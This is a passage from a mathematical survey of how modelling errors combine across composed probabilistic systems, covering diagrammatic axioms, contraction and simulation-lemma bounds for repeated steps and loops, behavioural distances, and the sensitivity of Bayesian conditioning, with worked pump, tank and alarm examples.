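| 5 | H =_0.02 H′ | Plant error |
| 6 | copy ; ((S′ ; C) ⊗ id) ; H =_0.02 copy ; ((S′ ; C) ⊗ id) ; H′ | Unchanged diagram before the plant |
| 7 | copy ; ((S ; C) ⊗ id) ; H =_0.03 copy ; ((S′ ; C) ⊗ id) ; H′ | Triangle rule on lines 4 and 6 |

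Line 7 bounds the total error by 0.03. To see how close this is, suppose the level starts high. In the reference system, it stays high with probability

0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0770.

In the model, the probability is 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0484. The difference is 0.0286, just under the bound. From a low level the difference is 0.001, so the true distance between the two systems is 0.0286. Using the larger component error instead of the sum would give a false bound of 0.02.

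### What completeness does and does not provide

The true distance of 0.0286 also has a derivation, by completeness. When the starting level is high, the exact equations reduce each system to a single coin, with probability 0.0770 for the reference and 0.0484 for the model. The two coins share a part of weight 0.9714, and the coin rule gives 0.0286 for the rest. This derivation uses every probability in the table, whereas the derivation of 0.03 uses only the three component errors.

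The component errors alone do not determine the true distance. Suppose the model's sensor reads "high" with probability 0.96 instead of 0.98 when the level is high, and nothing else changes. The component errors are still 0.01, 0 and 0.02, but the sensor's error now raises the model's probability of staying high, which partly offsets the plant's error. That probability becomes 0.0668, and the distance between the systems falls to 0.0102. For other sensors and plants with the same component errors, the distance can be as large as 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0298. Any bound that depends only on these errors must allow for that case, so 0.03 is almost the best possible.

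Completeness also doesn't make the exact derivation easy to find. The general proof requires writing out every combination of inputs and outputs, which for a diagram with 20 input bits and 20 output bits can mean 2⁴⁰ probabilities, or about a trillion. Some diagrams, such as the random key, have much shorter derivations, but the theorem gives no method for finding them. By contrast, the derivation from component errors grows only with the number of boxes.

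### Bringing the two approaches together

The framework of Lobbia and colleagues could not express the system of Di Giorgio and colleagues, because the framework's axioms have no hypotheses. The system needs hypotheses for rules such as the coin rule, which derives a bound on a mixture from bounds on its parts. Sarkis and Zanasi (2026), in *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy*, allow axioms of the form "if these quantitative equations hold, so does this one". Their framework covers both the direct sum and the independent product.

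They use it to give complete axioms for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Rényi divergences. The central axiom for KL is its chain rule. Suppose a first bit is 1 with probability p in one process and q in the other. If the rest of the output differs by at most ε when the first bit is 1, and by at most δ when it is 0, then the divergence between the processes is at most

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + pε + (1 − p)δ.

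KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, so the triangle rule is not available and line 7 of the control-system derivation would be invalid. The sequential rule still allows both parts to change at once and adds their divergences. For the original sensor and plant models, the divergences are 0.00391 and 0.00575, so the rule bounds the total by 0.00966. The true total is 0.00759.

For the independent product, the axioms of Sarkis and Zanasi again cover only maps between bit strings. They build on a complete set of exact equations, and nobody has yet found one that covers all finite sets under this product.

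*A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026) gives sound and complete diagram rules for the distance between finite-state processes that make choices without probabilities and may contain loops. If n is the largest number of steps for which two processes are indistinguishable, their distance is 2^(−n), so a later difference counts for less.

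### Wires with their own distances

None of these systems axiomatises the Kantorovich distance between diagrams, which depends on how far apart the outcomes are. In the theory of ordinary terms, a hypothesis about two variables can specify the distance between outcomes, but diagrams have no variables, and the direct-sum language has no way to express that the wire for "degraded" is closer to the wire for "OK" than the wire for "failed" is.

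Lobbia and colleagues conclude that the diagrams would have to carry quantitative information about their inputs and outputs, but leave open how to represent it. Sarkis and Zanasi add hypotheses that compare diagrams, not the states on a wire, and they also leave spaces with distances between their points to future work.

A solution would also have to handle boxes that stretch distances. The pump's map P has a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, and copying doubles distances under the sum metric, so the rule that an unchanged diagram leaves the error at δ would fail for both. Each box would need its own constant, as in the type systems that count uses, and the rules would have to multiply errors by these constants along every path through the diagram.

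## Errors over many steps and in loops

A forecast of pump failures may run the same one-step map hundreds of times. If the map has error ε in total variation, the error after T steps is at most Tε, which can be proved by replacing the exact map with the approximate one, one copy at a time. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 after ten steps. After a hundred it is 1, the largest possible distance, so the bound is vacuous.

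The coupling argument that improved the bound a + b to a + b − ab also works here. If two coupled simulations have agreed so far, they agree for one more step with probability at least 1 − ε. The total error after T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is about 0.634 for ε = 0.01 and T = 100.

Without more information, this is the best possible bound. Suppose the reference machine never fails, but the model's machine fails permanently with probability 0.01 at each step. After T steps the two are exactly 1 − 0.99^T apart. (An average measure of each step's error, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can give a bound that grows only with √T.)

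### Systems that forget their errors

The Dobrushin contraction coefficient of a stochastic map f measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one:

α = max tv(f(x), f(x′)), taken over all pairs of inputs x and x′.

If α = 0, the output does not depend on the input at all. If α = 1, some two inputs have no possible output in common. The coefficient is also the Lipschitz constant of f when any two distinct states are at distance 1. The Kantorovich distance is then the total variation distance, so the earlier bound for repeated steps applies with L = α. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most α and adds at most ε, so the total after T steps is at most

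ε (1 + α + α² + … + α^(T−1)) ≤ ε/(1 − α).

When α is below 1, this limit holds however long the model runs. As before, the coefficient can be that of either the reference map or the model.

Suppose a working machine breaks down with probability 0.10 at each step, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.30. The probability of working one step later is then 0.90 for a working machine and 0.30 for a broken one, so α = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If an engineer misestimates the breakdown probability as 0.11, then ε = 0.01 and the error never exceeds 0.01/0.40 = 0.025.

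In the long run, the machine is broken 0.10/0.40 = 25% of the time, and the model predicts 0.11/0.41 = 26.8%. The true long-run gap of 0.018 is smaller than the bound because the model's error occurs only when the machine is working, which is 75% of the time.

The next table compares the bounds for ε = 0.01 with the true worst-case errors of this machine and of the pump, where Q again replaces P.

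| Steps | Tε | 1 − (1 − ε)^T | Contraction bound for the machine | True error, machine | True error, pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99996 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

### When failure is permanent

The pump has a contraction coefficient of 1 because two of its inputs have no output in common. After one step, a pump that was OK is either OK or degraded, while a pump that had failed is still failed. The bound ε/(1 − α) is therefore infinite.

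Looking several steps ahead helps only in principle. The coefficient for t steps of P is the probability that a pump that starts OK has not failed after t steps, and this falls below 1. The sum of these coefficients is the pump's mean lifetime, which is 170 steps under P, so the total error is at most 170 × 0.01 = 1.70. Using Q instead gives a mean lifetime of 106 steps and a bound of 1.06. Both bounds exceed 1, so they are useless.

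The pump's true error peaks at 0.182 after 131 steps. It then declines because both models predict that the pump will eventually fail, but this decline doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the pump will fail this year.

Even this eventual agreement can disappear when a system has two different permanent outcomes. Suppose that at each step a plant shuts down safely with probability 0.01 and leaks with probability 0.001, and that both outcomes are final. The plant eventually leaks with probability 0.001/0.011 ≈ 0.091. If the model uses a leak probability of 0.002, its one-step error is only 0.001, but it predicts an eventual leak with probability 0.002/0.012 ≈ 0.167. The gap of 0.076 is about 76 times the one-step error and is permanent, so a modeller can't rely on the effects of errors to fade over time when harm is irreversible.

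### Discounting and the simulation lemma

A standard way to handle long horizons in reinforcement learning is to discount future rewards. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, receives a reward, and moves to a random next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t for a fixed 0 ≤ γ < 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ).

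In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), Kearns and Singh study an agent that learns a model from experience. They show that discounting gives the problem an effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and everything after step 461 adds at most 1. They also prove in their simulation lemma that if every transition probability and reward in the model is accurate enough, every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in reality.

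Kearns and Singh's proof sets aside all paths that use a transition with probability below some small β. Such paths are rare in both systems. On the other paths, an error of η in a transition probability is a relative error of at most η/β, which compounds over the T steps. Choosing β = √η balances the errors from the two groups of paths, but η must then be very small. For three states, 100 steps, known rewards and a total return between 0 and 1, the proof's inequalities require η below about 8 × 10^(−10) to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Adding total variation errors step by step gives the same guarantee whenever η ≤ 0.00067. Kearns and Singh's condition is still good enough to show that the agent can learn in polynomial time, which was their aim.

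The now standard form of the lemma bounds the error of each whole distribution instead of each entry. If the rewards are exact and each transition has a total variation error of at most ε, the two values differ by at most

γε/(1 − γ)².

The proof is recursive. Misplacing a probability of ε changes expected future value by at most ε/(1 − γ). This change occurs one step from now, so it is discounted by γ. If the largest gap in value is Δ, then Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

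Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this recursion charges for a fresh misplacement of ε at every step, and these soon add up to more than the whole distribution. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step, as in the coupling argument above. Summing the discounted errors gives

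1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| γ | Largest possible value | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is exactly tight. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever in one system, but in the other it leads to a permanent state with no reward with probability ε at each step. So the worst case for the simulation lemma is an irreversible failure that is possible in only one of the two systems. The standard bound is the linear approximation to theirs for small errors, so no better linear bound exists.

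They also cover a fixed number of steps without discounting. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step at which the pump has not failed. Over 100 steps, the older recursion bounds the error in expected uptime by 49.5 steps and the sharper one by 36.6. Starting from OK, the expected uptime is 77.7 steps under P and 66.8 under Q, so the actual error is 10.9 steps.

An exact identity shows why the true gap can be much smaller than these bounds. Jamieson uses it as the simulation lemma in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington. The difference in value is γ times a discounted sum over the states the model visits, where each visit contributes the change in expected future value caused by the error in that transition. For the repairable machine with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per working step, being broken lowers future value by only 2.46, because repair usually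 comes soon. Each visit to the working state therefore contributes 0.01 × 2.46 = 0.0246. The model makes 73.8 discounted visits to that state, so the gap is 0.99 × 0.0246 × 73.8 = 1.8, far below 49.7.

These results compare the same policy in two systems. An agent that chooses the best policy in its model can lose up to twice the bound for a single policy, since the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the chosen one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound rises from 49.7 to 99.4, which leaves almost no guarantee. Discounting also gives little weight to distant events. At this rate, a disaster 461 steps away counts for less than 1% of a disaster now, which may suit a financial return but is hard to defend for a reactor.

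### Distances between behaviours

The bounds so far compare maps on the same set of states, but two models of one machine may have different states. A behavioural distance compares two states by everything an observer could see from each one onward. *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi* (Gebler, Larsen and Tini, 2016) describes the construction, which goes back to Desharnais and colleagues and to van Breugel and Worrell.

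For a Markov chain, two states that look different are at distance 1. For two states that look alike,

d(s, t) = λ W_d(next(s), next(t)),

where next(s) is the distribution of the state after s, λ is a discount factor of at most 1, and W_d is the Kantorovich distance with d itself as the metric on states. The definition is circular, so d has to be a fixed point: putting it into the right-hand side must give it back. To find it, set every distance to 0 and apply the rule repeatedly. After k rounds, the distances account for differences visible in the first k observations. They rise towards the least fixed point, which is the behavioural distance. Choosing the least one matters when λ = 1. For two identical machines that never fail, the equation is then just d = d, which any number solves, and the sensible answer is 0.

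As an example, compare a machine W that never fails with a machine W′ that fails permanently with probability 0.01 at each step. Working and failed look different, so they are at distance 1, and the equation becomes

d = λ(0.99 d + 0.01 × 1).

The solution is 0.083 for λ = 0.9, 0.497 for λ = 0.99 and 1 for λ = 1. The value 0.497 is also Lobel and Parr's bound for γ = 0.99, as a fraction of the largest possible value, because the example they use to show that their bound is tight is the same pair of machines.

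If a state offers several actions without probabilities attached, Gebler and colleagues compare the resulting sets of distributions with the Hausdorff distance. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup extended the idea to decision processes with rewards in 2004. Their distance d between two states is the maximum, over all actions, of the difference in reward plus γ times the Kantorovich distance between the distributions over next states. It bounds the difference between the two states' optimal values. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left, using the dual form of the Kantorovich distance to show that if the values with k steps left are nonexpansive for d, so are the values with k + 1 steps left. Lobel and Parr note that such a distance combines errors in rewards and transitions, and can compare processes with entirely different state spaces.

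### Fixed points as a rule of proof

Equational rules can derive these distances in the theory of Markov processes by Bacci and colleagues. Let run(x) mean "work for one step, then x", with distances shrinking by a factor of λ = 0.9. The two machines satisfy

W = run(W) and W′ = run(W′ +_0.99 failed).

If W and W′ are within e of each other, the interpolation axiom implies that they are also within 0.9(0.99e + 0.01). Repeating this step from e = 1 gives bounds of 0.9, 0.811, 0.732, and so on, which approach 0.083. Proving that the limit is itself a bound requires the limit rule.

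Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2021), in *Fixed-Points for Quantitative Equational Logics*, add a rule that reaches it at once. Let t be an operation that shrinks distances by a factor of a < 1, and let m be its fixed point. If u is within ε of t(u), then u is within ε/(1 − a) of m. The proof takes one line:

d(u, m) ≤ d(u, t(u)) + d(t(u), t(m)) ≤ ε + a d(u, m).

For the two machines, let t(x) = run(x +_0.99 failed), whose fixed point is W′. This map shrinks distances by a factor of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and moves W by at most 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The distance between W and W′ is therefore at most 0.009/(1 − 0.891) = 0.009/0.109 ≈ 0.083, and this bound equals the exact distance.

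For the repairable machine, the same argument gives a bound that equals the long-run gap. One step of the model moves the reference's long-run distribution by 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, and the model's coefficient is 0.59, so the bound on the distance between the two long-run distributions is 0.0075/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.018.

A term may contain several loops, so Mardare and colleagues record how strongly each operation depends on each of its arguments. The mixture x +_0.9 y has weights 0.9 and 0.1. Taking the fixed point in x divides the weight of y by 1 − 0.9, which gives 0.1/0.1 = 1. This is correct because the fixed point is y itself. Since a weight of 1 does not shrink distances, the rules do not allow another fixed point in y. Mardare and colleagues prove that the extended system is sound and complete for complete metric spaces with distances of at most 1. Their main example is the Bellman equation,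 whose fixed point is the value of a policy. With rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, 44 iterations bring any starting guess within 0.01 of the true value.

In *Central Limits via Dilated Categories*, Basold, Flynn-Connolly and colleagues (2026) extend the fixed-point theorem to categories. They assign a magnitude to each map, so that the magnitude of a process with many steps estimates its worst-case rate of convergence. They observe that Markov categories are not designed to capture such rates, and suggest combining the two approaches in future work. They apply their framework to the central limit theorem, so it does not yet give error bounds for composed world models.

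### Ways of combining processes

Process calculi are small languages for describing systems that act and communicate. Gebler and colleagues calculate how far apart two composite processes can be when their parts are close, and prove that nearly all these bounds are attained. For parts at behavioural distance 0.01, the bounds are:

| Combination | No discount (λ = 1) | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two processes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
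| Two processes in sequence | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Two processes in parallel, in step with each other | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| Ten repetitions | 0.0956 | 0.0626 |
| Endless repetition | 1 | 0.0909 |

Without discounting, the bounds are the total variation formulas, which are a + b − ab for sequence and parallel and 1 − (1 − ε)^T for ten repetitions (T = 10). For endless loops, the distance can be 1 however small the nonzero difference between the parts, so only exact equality of the parts guarantees that the loops are close. With discounting at λ = 0.9, the endless loop amplifies small distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

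A loop with a built-in chance of stopping doesn't need the discount. Gebler and colleagues consider an operator that keeps creating copies of a process but stops with probability p each time. Its amplification factor is at most 1/p, which is again 10 when p = 0.1.

They argue that the right requirement on an operator is uniform continuity, meaning that for every tolerance on the whole, there is a tolerance on the parts that guarantees it. An engineer can therefore work backwards from the tolerance on the whole. To keep an endless loop with λ = 0.9 within 0.05 of its reference, it is enough for the loop's body to be within 0.0052.

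A copy operator modelled on the fork command of operating systems shows how weak this requirement can be. Every process forks into two in each round, so k rounds produce 2^k copies. If two processes differ by 0.01 after ten rounds of forking, the distance between them is 0.0035 when λ = 0.9. The copy operator raises this distance to 0.349, a factor of 100, because at least one of the 1,024 copies will almost certainly differ. With smaller differences and more rounds, the factor grows without limit. The operator is still uniformly continuous when λ < 1, because later rounds of forking count for less.

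*Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators* (2014) shows how to calculate such amplification from an operator's rules. Its condition for staying within a required bound limits how many times the operator may replicate its arguments as they run, much as grades limit how many times a typed program may use a value.

### Feedback

In most control systems, the output of one step affects the input to the next. Di Giorgio and colleagues represent such a loop by unrolling it into k copies of its body, with a wire that carries the state from each copy to the next. The total error is then at most kε. In their cryptographic setting, the error per round is negligible, so the total is too. For example, 128 rounds with an error of 2^(−128) each have a total error of at most 2^(−121).

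Feedback can also make errors shrink faster. In the earlier tank example, if the drain stays closed, a high level stays high with probability 0.95 and a low level becomes high with probability 0.10, so the coefficient is 0.85. With the sensor and controller working, these probabilities are 0.077 and 0.098, and the coefficient falls to 0.021. The component errors gave a one-step bound of 0.03 for the controlled tank, so its total error never exceeds 0.03/0.979 = 0.031. The same one-step bound for the uncontrolled tank would allow a total error of up to 0.03/0.15 = 0.20.

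Some loops have no natural time step, because two components settle into a balance. Suppose x = f(y) and y = g(x), where f and g have Lipschitz constants a and b, and their models have errors ε and δ. Any error in x passes through g and f before it returns to x, so it comes back multiplied by at most ab. If ab < 1, the error in x is at most

(ε + aδ)/(1 − ab).

Control engineers call ab < 1 a small-gain condition. One component may amplify errors as long as the other reduces them enough. Mardare and colleagues prove a related result for loops of two operations, and show that it makes no difference where one cuts the loop to calculate its fixed point. Their operations never stretch distances, so only one of the two needs to shrink them.

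Suppose a room warms by 2 °C for each extra kilowatt of heating, and its thermostat changes the heating by 0.3 kW for each degree. The product of these two constants is 0.6. If the room model is off by at most 0.01 °C and the thermostat model by at most 0.02 kW, the predicted temperature is off by at most (0.01 + 2 × 0.02)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.125 °C.

The condition ignores the direction of the feedback. A thermostat reduces the heating when the room gets warmer, so the error is really at most 0.05/1.6 = 0.031 °C. If the thermostat responds by 0.6 kW per degree, the product is 1.2 and the small-gain bound no longer applies, although the error in the balance point is even smaller, at 0.023 °C. But if the thermostat acts on the previous reading and the room responds fully before the next one, each correction turns a deviation of 1 °C into one of 1.2 °C in the opposite direction, so the temperature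 swings more and more widely around the balance point.

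## Conditioning on observations can enlarge errors

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that something has already gone wrong. Answering this requires conditioning: discard every outcome that is inconsistent with the observed event E, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. For a joint distribution μ,

μ(A | E) = μ(A and E)/μ(E).

The distribution of the unknown quantity is called the prior before the observation and the posterior after it. The probability μ(E) is called the evidence. Conditioning divides by the evidence, so a small error can become a large one when the evidence is small.

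### A sharp bound

Suppose that μ and ν are within ε in total variation, and that both give E a positive probability. Then

tv(μ(· | E), ν(· | E)) ≤ ε / max(μ(E), ν(E)).

To prove this, call the two distributions μ and ν in such an order that μ(E) ≥ ν(E). For any event A inside E, dividing ν(A) by ν(E) gives at least as much as dividing it by μ(E), so

μ(A)/μ(E) − ν(A)/ν(E) ≤ (μ(A) − ν(A))/μ(E) ≤ ε/μ(E).

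This also covers events to which ν gives the larger conditional probability, because μ then gives the rest of E a larger conditional probability by the same amount.

A modeller who knows only the model's own evidence can divide by that instead. The bound still holds because the larger of the two evidences is at least as large as the model's.

### The alarm

Suppose a fault occurs with probability 0.001 and always triggers an alarm, which also sounds with probability 0.001 when there is no fault. A simplified model ignores faults.

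| Outcome | Reference | Model without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, alarm | 0.001 | 0 |
| No fault, alarm | 0.000999 | 0.001 |
| No fault, silence | 0.998001 | 0.999 |

The joint distributions are 0.001 apart. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.001/0.001999 ≈ 0.50 under the reference and 0 under the model. This difference equals the bound, so no better bound in terms of ε and the larger evidence is possible.

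One way to condition on the alarm is to run the simulation repeatedly until the alarm sounds, then keep only the last run. Under the reference this takes 500 runs on average, which explains the factor of 500. Each run has an error of 0.001, and 500 × 0.001 = 0.50.

A diagram that uses the joint model only once can't perform conditioning, because composition turns a mixture of inputs into the same mixture of outputs and conditioning does not. For example, an equal mixture of the two models above has a fault probability of 0.0005 and a posterior of 0.33, whereas the average of the two models' posteriors is 0.25.

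### Conditionals in Markov categories

Markov categories describe conditioning by an equation. Let f be a stochastic map from A to pairs (b, c). A conditional of f is a map that takes b and the original input a, and returns a distribution over c, such that

f(b, c | a) = f(b | a) f|_B(c | b, a).

Comfort and Lemay (2025) explain in *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss* that the equation means the probability of both outcomes is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. In a diagram, one discards c, copies b, and feeds one copy into the conditional to generate c again.

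Bayesian inversion is a special case of conditioning. A prior on X and a map k from X to Y give a joint distribution on X and Y. *Statistical models as natural transformations* (2026) defines the Bayesian inversion of k as a conditional of this distribution given Y, so it maps observations back to causes. *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (2017) proves that a Markov category has conditionals for all joint distributions exactly when it has all Bayesian inversions. Both always exist for finite sets and for the standard Borel spaces used in most of probability theory, but not for all measurable spaces.

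The equation does not determine the conditional completely. If f(b | a) = 0, both sides are zero for any conditional, so the conditional may return any distribution there, as *A category theory framework for Bayesian learning* (2021) states for finite sets. For example, if an alarm never sounds, one conditional can return "fault" after an alarm and another "no fault". Both satisfy the equation for the same joint distribution, so the input error is zero, but their worst-case distance is 1, the largest possible. No rule can therefore bound the distance between conditionals by the distance between joint distributions alone. In the other direction, combining the same marginal with conditionals within δ of each other gives joint distributions within δ of each other.

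Leaving the conditional undefined at impossible observations removes the arbitrary values. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) does this with partial maps, obtaining a least conditional with no made-up information. But conditioning is still unstable near such observations. Suppose a fault has probability t and always triggers the alarm. If the false-alarm rate is also t, the posterior probability of a fault given an alarm tends to 0.5 as t shrinks, but if the rate is t², it tends to 1. Both joint distributions approach the same distribution, in which the alarm never sounds, so no value at the limit could make conditioning continuous.

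A canonical choice of conditional can have the same problem. For Gaussian distributions, Comfort and Lemay describe one based on the Moore–Penrose inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every real matrix. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and suppose a sensor reads 0.01 × Z, so the reading determines Z exactly. If a simplified model rounds the 0.01 down to 0, the reading gives no information about Z, which remains standard normal. The two joint distributions are 0.008 apart in the Kantorovich distance, but after a reading of 0 the posteriors for Z are 0.80 apart.

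### Stability results for posteriors

Statisticians have studied the same problem for Bayesian inference. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability, or probability density, that it gives to the observed data. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, keeps the likelihood fixed and changes the prior. If the likelihood is scaled to be at most 1 and Z is its average under the prior, the posteriors differ by at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, improve this to

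(distance between priors + half the difference in evidence) / larger evidence,

and also prove a lower bound. For the alarm, these results give:

| Result | Change in the posterior |
|---|---|
| Sprungk, upper bound | 1.00 |
| Cvetković and Lie, upper bound | 0.75 |
| Sharp bound | 0.50 |
| Actual change | 0.50 |
| Cvetković and Lie, lower bound | 0.25 |

The sharp bound applies here because combining two priors at distance ε with the same likelihood gives joint distributions at distance ε. It also applies when the likelihood is a density, since a likelihood scaled to be at most 1 can be treated as the probability of an event.

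The lower bound matters because a large upper bound might only reflect loose estimates in the proof. In this case, a change of 0.001 in the prior must change the posterior by at least 0.25. Cvetković and Lie conclude that sensitivity will generally rise as the evidence shrinks.

Sprungk also proves bounds for errors in the likelihood and for other distances. When the prior changes, the bound for the Kantorovich distance also requires that the space be bounded, that the likelihood be Lipschitz, and that the change in the prior be small relative to the evidence.

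### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They start from a Bayesian model in which each parameter value gives a distribution for the data, and allow each distribution to change by a small amount α in total variation. They assume that the probability of the data landing in a small interval shrinks to zero with the interval's width, uniformly over parameters and locations. They prove that for every α, however small, if the measurements are precise enough, different perturbations can move the posterior value of any chosen quantity across at least the whole range that the original prior allowed, regardless of the data and the number of data points.

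One example is estimating the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from a single observation close to 0.5. Two models have a parameter θ, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and for large values of θ most of the probability lies near 1. The second model is almost the same as the first, but for θ below 0.999 it multiplies the density in a very narrow gap around 0.5 by 10^(−9). Before the observation, the expected mean is about 0.5 under both models. Afterwards, it is still about 0.5 under the first but close to 1 under the second, because only values of θ above 0.999 make the observation at all plausible there.

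The sharp bound shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose a gauge records a tank's level to the nearest millimetre over a range of 10 m, and all 10,000 readings are about equally likely. Each reading then has a probability of about 0.0001, so an error of 0.0001 in the joint distribution is enough to make the bound vacuous. With a more precise gauge, each reading is less probable, so an even smaller error is enough.

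The two sets of results are consistent because their assumptions differ:

- Sprungk fixes the data and the evidence, then considers small perturbations. Owhadi and colleagues fix the size of the perturbation, then let the measurements become precise enough for the evidence to be far smaller.
- Sprungk measures errors in the likelihood on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the prior. On this scale the factor of 10^(−9) is an error of about 20.7 for 99.9% of parameter values, which is not small. Under total variation it hardly registers, because the gap is so narrow.

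Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. In a fixed model where the evidence has positive probability, conditioning therefore cannot amplify errors without limit. The amplification can still be large, since the alarm example has only three possible outcomes and amplifies an error 500 times.

More data may not help either. Sprungk points out that one can remove all prior probability from a tiny region around the true parameter while changing the prior by very little. As data accumulate, the original posterior concentrates on the true parameter, but the perturbed one must concentrate elsewhere, so the distance between them tends to 1. The classical theorems in which data overwhelm the prior assume that the prior does not exclude the true parameter.

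### Limits on computing conditionals

Conditioning on continuous data can be impossible to compute even when the model is known exactly. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct a joint distribution that a program can compute to any accuracy, but no program can compute its conditional distribution, because it encodes the halting problem. They also prove that every general conditioning operation is discontinuous everywhere. For any joint distribution and exact observation, an arbitrarily small change can produce any desired posterior. Under suitable conditions, conditioning is computable for discrete data, for models with computable conditional densities, and for measurements with independent noise whose density is bounded and computable.

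### Requiring enough evidence

A modeller can refuse to condition on events that are too rare. If the joint error is ε and the posterior may be off by at most η, evidence of at least ε/η is enough. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, this threshold is 0.02, about ten times the alarm's probability. To use the alarm anyway, the modeller would have to reduce the joint error to about 0.0001. Coarser observations also help, since "the level is above 2 m" is much more probable than "the level is 2.013 m".

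Limiting this sensitivity also limits how much can be learned from the data. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this by requiring every candidate distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of a fixed reference value. The data can then multiply the odds between any two candidates by at most α². In their example, the largest prior probability of the event of interest is 0.5. The largest posterior probability is 0.5 for α = 1, where nothing can be learned, 0.8 for α = 2, and 0.99 for α = 10.

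Relative errors are easier to control under conditioning than absolute errors. If the model gets every joint probability right to within a factor r, it gets all posterior odds right to within r², however rare the evidence is. For r = 1.1, no posterior probability can be off by more than 0.048. This guarantee fails if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, as the model without faults does. Relative errors also accumulate with more data. Ten independent readings, each with an error factor of 1.1, can change the odds by 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times, enough to turn a posterior of 0.5 into 0.87.

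### Averaging over observations

The posterior error can be large after a rare observation and still be small on average. Let c(y) and c′(y) be the posteriors of the reference and the model after observation y, and let m and m′ be their distributions of observations. Then

Σ_y m(y) tv(c(y), c′(y)) ≤ ε + tv(m, m′) ≤ 2ε.

The left side is the distance from the reference's joint distribution to a hybrid that combines the model's posteriors c′ with the reference's observations m. This hybrid differs from the model's joint distribution only in how often each observation occurs, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality. For the alarm, the average posterior error is 0.001999 × 0.50 ≈ 0.001.

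This also makes it safe to use a conditional inside a larger model, provided its input has the right distribution. Fritz defines the conditional product of two joint distributions that share a variable. For example, one dataset might cover pump state and vibration, and another vibration and noise. The conditional product joins their distributions by assuming that pump state and noise are independent given vibration, and the result doesn't depend on which conditional one picks. If the two joint distributions are approximated with errors ε and δ, and the distribution of vibration is the same within the original pair and within the approximate pair, the average bound limits the error of the product to ε + 2δ, or 0.03 when both errors are 0.01.

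An average is a weak guarantee for safety, however. Suppose that ignoring a fault costs £1 million and shutting down costs £200,000. When the alarm sounds, shutting down has the lower expected cost under the reference model, but carrying on has the lower expected cost under the model without faults. Following the model without faults costs an extra £600 per time step on average, but an extra £300,000 per alarm.

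### Keeping the joint model

One can often postpone the division or avoid it. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) represents an observation as a partial map that deletes the outcomes inconsistent with it. The remaining probabilities form a subdistribution, whose total may be less than one. After an alarm, the reference leaves 0.001 for "fault" and 0.000999 for "no fault". The paper proves that normalising early and again at the end gives the same result as normalising only at the end, up to differences of probability zero.

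Deleting outcomes cannot increase the largest difference in the probability of an event, so the additive rules still apply until the final division. Suppose a process has three steps, each with an error of 0.001 and followed by an observation that has probability 1/2 given the earlier ones, in both the reference and the model. The later errors affect only the probability that has survived so far, so the total error before normalising is at most

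0.001 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.00175.

Dividing by the total evidence of 0.125 gives 0.014. Applying the sharp bound after each observation gives the same figure, so postponing the division does not improve the guarantee for the posterior.

Some questions can be answered from the joint model without the division. A policy that reacts to the alarm is a stochastic map, so one can attach it to the joint model and bound the probability that a fault occurs and the policy does not respond to it. The error in that probability is at most the joint error, 0.001. A specification that limits the probability of a fault *given* an alarm still requires the division, with its factor of 500.

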